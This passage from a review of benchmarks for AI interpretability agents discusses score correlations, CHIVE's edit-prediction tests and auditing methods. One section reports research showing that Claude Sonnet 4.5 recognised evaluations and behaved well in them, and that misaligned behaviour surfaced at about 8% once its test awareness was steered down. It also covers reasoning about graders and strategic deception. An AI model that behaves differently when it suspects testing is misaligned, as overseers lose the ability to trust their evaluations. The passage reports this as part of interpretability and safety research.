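The choice of scores matters more. In one Portuguese run, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a feature that separated Portuguese from everything else perfectly and steered Gemma slightly better than the expert's (88.8 against 85.0). Its rank score was 3.97, which means that it sat about 49 times further down the list of active features, and its overall score was 64 against the expert's 95. Someone who wanted to make Gemma write Portuguese would have been happy with either. Averaging only activation and steering would move Sol from seventh place to fifth and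 cut its distance from Kimi from 8.5 points to 1.5. (Sol and Luna also ran in a different agent program from the other eight, so the gaps don't come from the language models alone.)

Tan and colleagues also compared their overall scores with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite measure of general ability, and report a strong rank correlation of 0.80. It rests on four models:

| Model | General index | SAEScientist-Bench overall |
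|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 51 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47 | 59.6 |

The usual way to get a confidence interval for a correlation is to convert it with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which makes its error roughly normal with standard error $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. With $r = 0.8$ and $n = 4$,

$$\operatorname{artanh}(0.8) \pm 1.96 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{4-3}} = 1.10 \pm 1.96$$

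Converting back gives an interval from about −0.70 to 0.996. The approximation is crude with four models, but counting orderings supports the same conclusion. Of the 24 possible orders of four models, four give a rank correlation of at least 0.8 with the index, so a benchmark unrelated to general ability would reach that level one time in six. The same correlation across all ten agents would have an interval from 0.34 to 0.95. Kimi K3, which came first, is not among the four models.

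A firm correlation would raise a harder question, whether the benchmark says anything that the general index doesn't. Write $S$ for the benchmark score, $G$ for general ability and $V$ for success on real interpretability questions. The correlation between $S$ and $V$ among agents of equal general ability is

$$r_{SV\cdot G} = \frac{r_{SV} - r_{SG}\,r_{VG}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SG}^2)(1-r_{VG}^2)}}$$

Suppose general ability correlates at 0.8 with both the benchmark and real success, and the benchmark correlates at 0.7 with real success. That last figure sounds like good news, but the formula gives only 0.17. A team could have picked nearly as good an agent from the general index, at no cost. For a known-answer benchmark to earn its keep in choosing between language models, it has to pick up something the index misses, such as whether an agent misreads its own measurements. (General indexes can't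 help with choosing between two tools or prompts for the same model, so a benchmark has less competition there.)

### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

The randomNum example comes from CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that produces answer keys for natural behaviour by running experiments. It collects 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real user conversations. An investigator agent, usually running on Claude Opus 4.6, picks out something unexpected, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs after each edit. One investigation costs $1 to $2.

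Karvonen and colleagues base their claims only on the measured results, not on the investigator's explanation. One such claim is "renaming the parameters would change how often the model misstates the range". A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by 50 percentage points or more, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims are still plausible, since the investigator thought them worth testing.

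They then asked whether interpretability tools help an agent tell true claims from false ones. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and the claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. It can call one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, an SAE with a description of each feature, or a natural-language autoencoder, which is a model trained to describe an activation in words.

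None of the tools beat reading the conversation alone, on either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor, and with a reasoning model as the subject. Claude Fable 5 spent a night tuning the prompts and settings for each tool and found no improvement. The tools helped with some answers, for instance by revealing that a model had memorised an association, but they misled the agent about as often.

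Karvonen and colleagues suggest why tools that had helped on planted behaviours did poorly here. Planting a behaviour through narrow training leaves traces in the activations, so an agent can look for whatever doesn't belong in the context. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter name. The tools report both the parameter names and the range, but not that one leads to the other. A judge found the cause explicitly stated in the autoencoder's output for only 0.6% of the true claims.

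This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether gains on planted behaviours carry over, but two things changed at once: the behaviours became natural, and the question changed from "what is this model hiding?" to "would this edit matter?" An activation oracle could be useless for predicting whether an edit matters and still useful for finding a hidden behaviour that arose naturally. The contrast is also weaker than it looks for SAEs, because they gave Sheshadri and colleagues little benefit on any kind of AuditBench model.

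The result does agree with Pando, where Zhong and colleagues also asked which parts of the input decide the answer and found that gradients helped more than SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues tested no gradient tool. They excluded tools that change the prompt or the activations, because using one would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. A gradient is a borderline case, since it estimates the effect of a small change without making one. Testing gradients on CHIVE's claims would be the most direct check available on whether Pando's ranking of tools holds for natural behaviour.

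CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict the effects of edits to their own prompts. Both models improved on investigations they had not seen in training. They also got better at a different task, which was to say whether a hint in the prompt had changed their answer. Goel and colleagues' adapters transferred less widely. However, neither Qwen model clearly outperformed Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversation, and training models to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results.

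### What developers have done with their own models

Anthropic built auditing agents in 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues made AuditBench partly because earlier work offered only a handful of models with known problems to test such agents on. But published accounts of interpretability on frontier models mostly describe people using tools. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards (safety reports published with its models) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 describe using interpretability to investigate whether a model suspected a test without saying so, reasoned about its grader, or had unexpressed negative emotions. These cases have no known answers to check the findings against, and most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust them.

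The Sonnet 4.5 case shows what success can look like. According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic researchers computed a direction in the activations from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it to make the model less aware of being tested, they found misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 8%. SAEs, which are much more elaborate, did no better than this vector.

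A score for this kind of work would be hard to define. Several other vectors also stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't bring out the bad behaviour, so scoring agents on that would have been misleading. Rewarding a higher rate of bad behaviour would be worse, since an agent could raise it by steering the model towards misbehaviour. Google DeepMind reports that Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work, uses objective tasks as a last check on a finding and is wary of focusing on them during the research. That suits a team with good judgement, but it gives no signal for training an agent.

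Published successes may also make the tools look more useful than they were. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four cases where researchers had used the natural-language autoencoder to explain odd model behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because faulty training data paired translated prompts with replies in the original language. In another, a model kept stating a wrong answer after reasoning to the right one, because it had memorised the problem with a wrong label. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four from a description of the behaviour. The descriptions left out the causes, but the people who wrote them knew the causes, which may have helped Opus. Still, if a good language model can propose the answer without examining the model's internals, agents that work on such questions will differ mainly in how well they test their guesses, and AgenticInterpBench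 leaves this out of its official scores.

Outside interpretability, the method that Anthropic took from its weak-to-strong search to Claude Sonnet 4 produced a gain within the noise.

### More realistic toys or real models

The argument for building better test models is that they leave fewer reasons to distrust an explanation than ordinary models do. When the true circuit is known, the main remaining question is whether the model is realistic enough, and builders can work on that. A summary by one of *InterpBench*'s creators describes its semi-synthetic models as a realistic setting in which the true circuit is still known.

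If benchmark builders train a model in the ordinary way, they can't be sure that it learned the algorithm they had in mind. If they force it to learn that algorithm, the forcing or the algorithm itself may be unrealistic. Exams for language models don't have this problem, because a right answer to a chemistry question is right whatever produced it. People can therefore push up an exam score without much thought, but a higher score on InterpBench needs as much scrutiny as any other scientific claim.

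Google DeepMind's list of "robustly useful" settings for research leaves out toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 small, and models with deliberately planted behaviours, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. This is partly due to the team's experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations with few features, and says it learned little in the first six months about whether they were useful. It learned far more from trying them on practical tasks, such as building a classifier that keeps working on unfamiliar data, where they mostly disappointed. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition proposal, also argues that highly controlled benchmarks add little to the understanding of frontier models. It asks entrants instead to work out whether a model that solves hard problems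 reasons soundly or will fail when the problem changes.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. DeepMind's examples of good proxy tasks (measurable stand-ins for the real goal) include giving a model a hidden goal and having investigator agents look for it, which is AuditBench's design. DeepMind asks that such projects meet a higher standard, which is that success should make you believe you have made progress on the goal. It also warns that a proxy can fail when researchers optimize for it. A lie detector that catches only a model writing "I should lie now" would do very well on a test full of such confessions and miss strategic deception. A blogger's reply, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects to the whole approach and argues that researchers should commit either to understanding how the model works or to improving the metric.

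Tests on real models have a weakness that Karvonen and colleagues admit in CHIVE: the questions can be answered without interpretability tools. Anyone who can run Gemma can rename the parameters in a prompt and see what happens. The tools are most valuable where no such experiment exists, but nobody can write an answer key for those questions. A compiled transformer has a known mechanism but doesn't resemble the models people worry about. CHIVE covers natural behaviour, but only where editing a prompt can settle the question. Testing agents on both seems sensible, because an agent could fail in different ways on each.

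No published study appears to have correlated agents' scores on a known-answer benchmark with their success on questions about frontier models. The closest is HyVE's test on Llama, which used three language models and one circuit. A proper study would test the same agents on AgenticInterpBench or Pando and on claims like CHIVE's about a recent model, then compare the results after controlling for general ability. It would need about 30 agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at equal general ability. Ten agents, the number SAEScientist-Bench tested, would be enough only if the correlation were above about 0.8.
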